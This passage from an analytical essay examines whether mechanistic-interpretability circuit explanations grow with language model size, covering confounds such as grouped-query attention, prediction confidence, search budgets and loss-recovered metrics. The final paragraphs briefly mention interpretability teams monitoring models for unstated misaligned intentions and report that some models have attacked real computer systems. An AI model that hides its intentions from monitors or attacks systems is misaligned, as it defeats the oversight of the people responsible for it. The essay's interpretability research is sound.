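Venkatesh attributes the difference between the families to grouped-query attention, in which several heads share the same keys and values. In these Qwen models, six or seven heads share each set, so disabling one set disrupts all the heads that share it. If this explanation is right, each counted unit covers more of the model in Qwen than in Pythia, and part of the apparent concentration comes from the larger unit. The two families also differ in training data and methods, and Venkatesh says a proper test would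 need matched models with and without grouped-query attention.

In the two larger Qwen models, the most important heads for the Mary-and-John task and for recalling facts are in the first attention layer. This could mean that each task has a very compact circuit, or that the models depend on these heads to process any text, as with the general-purpose components that Li and Subramani found in circuits for different tasks. Removing heads from other layers did little damage, but that doesn't rule out the second explanation. Removing the first-layer heads and testing the models on unrelated text would help distinguish the two.

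### What else changes with size

Larger models usually predict text better, so they tend to give their top token a higher probability. Oskin found that confident predictions rest on fewer components. Suppose that in two models a prediction with a probability between 0.3 and 0.6 takes 100 components, and a more confident one takes 40. If 70% of the small model's predictions and 30% of the large model's are in the lower range, the averages are

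small model: 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 40 = 82

large model: 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 40 = 58

The large model appears to need fewer components, although both models need the same number at any given level of confidence. Oskin counts only predictions with a probability of at least 0.3, which excludes very uncertain ones, but the rest can still differ in confidence. If his larger models are more confident above that minimum, his counts understate how much the explanation grows with model size for equally confident predictions.

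Most of the tasks are simple enough for small models to do. Copying a token or choosing between two names may not use the additional things a larger model has learned, so a constant circuit size on these tasks is little evidence about behaviours that only larger models have. *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026) found more compact circuits for tasks with a clean mathematical definition and more distributed circuits for natural language. Li and Subramani also list the lack of generative and multi-step tasks as a limitation of their study, and none of their models has more than 4 billion parameters.

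Searching for an explanation also gets harder as models grow. On twelve-layer models, Oskin's search for a sufficient set finishes in a few dozen runs of the model. On a 24-layer model, the search reaches a limit ten times higher for a minority of predictions. A faster search doesn't necessarily help. In the Pythia models above 160 million parameters, edges ranked by integrated gradients recovered only 2 to 15% of the model's accuracy, while circuits of the same size from a slower search recovered 79 to 99%. The slower search took about 736 GPU-hours for the whole study. Someone who used a fast method on all the models and added edges until the circuits worked could easily mistake a worsening search for explanations that grow quickly with model size.

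Equal percentages of loss recovered don't solve the problem of matching fidelity either. Suppose that a small model has a loss of 4.0, a large one has a loss of 2.0, and ablating everything raises both to 10.8. An explanation that recovers 95% leaves an extra loss of

small model: 0.05 × (10.8 − 4.0) = 0.34

large model: 0.05 × (10.8 − 2.0) = 0.44

So the same percentage allows more extra loss in the large model, where extra loss also matters more because training has diminishing returns. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, considers a rise in loss from 4.5 to 5.0 much less serious than one from 1.5 to 2.0. If, for illustration, the part of the loss above an unavoidable 1.7 halves with every hundredfold increase in training compute, the explanation of the small model recovers 40% of the compute and the explanation of the large one recovers 0.25%. The exact figures depend on that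 assumption. In the same discussion, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, says the right curve is hard to find for most models. He prefers to report the change in loss, which at least avoids the arbitrary baseline.

### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

For a model M, a set of prompts and a unit of counting, we can define

size(M, ε) = the fewest components that keep the average KL divergence from M at or below ε

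and compare this number for the small and the large model at the same ε. The ablation has to be the same too, since changing the replacement values can change which components a circuit needs. One value of ε isn't enough, because the curves can cross, as they did for Elimadi's two copies of GPT-2 small. The result should therefore be a pair of curves, with the count, the share and the bits for each point.

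*Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) shows why it helps to fix faithfulness and let circuit size vary, although it compares tasks instead of models. It first gave every task in Qwen3-8B a circuit with 2.5% of the edges. Some of these circuits could also do arithmetic that wasn't part of their task, probably because they included edges they didn't need. When the paper instead used the smallest circuit for each task with faithfulness above 0.85, the circuits did worse on other tasks, and language and arithmetic separated more clearly. A fixed percentage would cause the same problem between models, since it allows many more edges in a large graph than in a small one.

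The prompts need matching as well. Both models should do the task well and make the compared predictions with similar confidence. But this matching removes some of what makes the larger model different, including the hard questions that only it can answer. Matched predictions are appropriate for testing whether the same computation takes more components in a larger model, but someone auditing everything the larger model does should use its ordinary workload and expect part of any difference to come from that workload.

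The unit being counted should mean the same thing in both models. Neurons are easier to match than edges or shared attention heads, though a neuron in a wider model still has more weights. Learned features add another problem because researchers choose the size of each dictionary. Training models from one family on the same data, with several random seeds per size, would show whether a difference between sizes is larger than the variation between runs.

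The remaining problem is the search, which returns an upper bound on size(M, ε). The ratio of two upper bounds can be too high or too low. If both models need 50 components, but the search returns 55 for the small one and 120 for the large one, the explanation seems to have more than doubled in size. Giving both searches the same budget would favour the small model. It would be better to increase each budget until the circuit stops shrinking, and to test the search on models of both sizes with a deliberately built-in circuit. Every failed search should stay in the results as a prediction that needs an unknown number of components.

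None of the studies here meets all of these conditions. Oskin's Qwen models share a family and a method but differ in confidence, and each comes from a single training run. The two larger Pythia graphs match exactly but differ in fidelity. The evidence suggests that the number of components directly behind one easy prediction grows more slowly than the model. The evidence that this holds at equal fidelity, or for harder behaviour, is much weaker.

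### How far this is from frontier models

The largest models in Oskin's comparison have 7 billion parameters, while the largest open models now have more than a trillion. The behaviours differ even more in scale, since Oskin counts components for one token at a time and current systems work for hours on a single task. If each token in a thousand-token answer from Qwen 2.5 7B used 191 components, the whole answer could involve between 191 and 191,000 components, the latter being 30% of the model. In each of the other eleven outside models, Oskin found that at least 71% of the components appeared in only one prediction's set. If Qwen 2.5 7B is similar, its total is unlikely to be near the lower end, but the count for one token isn't enough to determine it.

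Some researchers are nevertheless optimistic about very large models. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) says Goodfire also reported that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised the loss by only 2.9% in mixture-of-experts models, which run only some of their neurons on each token. If the result holds up, a large share of a large model's activity is dispensable. But the remaining 8% could still be a huge number of neurons (80,000 if a million are available for a token), and describing each one separately wouldn't explain how they combine.

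Anthropic's interpretability team, which has access to one of the strongest models in the world, now places less emphasis on complete accounts. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey announced that the team had shifted towards work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. This includes monitoring models for unstated misaligned intentions and investigating why they misbehaved in particular incidents. The Google DeepMind team had described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

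Lindsey writes that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proven difficult, but that difficulty doesn't show how large such an account would be. Complete explanations might be too big to use, the tools for finding them might be too inaccurate, or other work might be more urgent. Lindsey gives urgency as a major reason, since some models have already attacked real computer systems. Someone investigating such an attack needs the part of the explanation that bears on one action, and may be able to test that part without knowing how many components the rest would require.
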